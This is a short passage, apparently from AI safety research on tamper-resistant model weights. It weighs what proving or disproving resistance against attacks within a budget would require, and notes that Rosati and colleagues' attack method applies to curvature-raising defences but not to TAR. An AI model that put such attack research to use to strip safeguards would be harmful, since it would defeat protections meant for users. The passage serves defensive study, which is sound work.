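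Showing that resistant weights exist for a given budget would require finding useful weights and proving that every attack within that budget fails on them. Ruling them out would require a method of attack that succeeds within the budget on any useful weights. Rosati and colleagues have such a method for defences that work by raising curvature without limit, but TAR isn't one of them.
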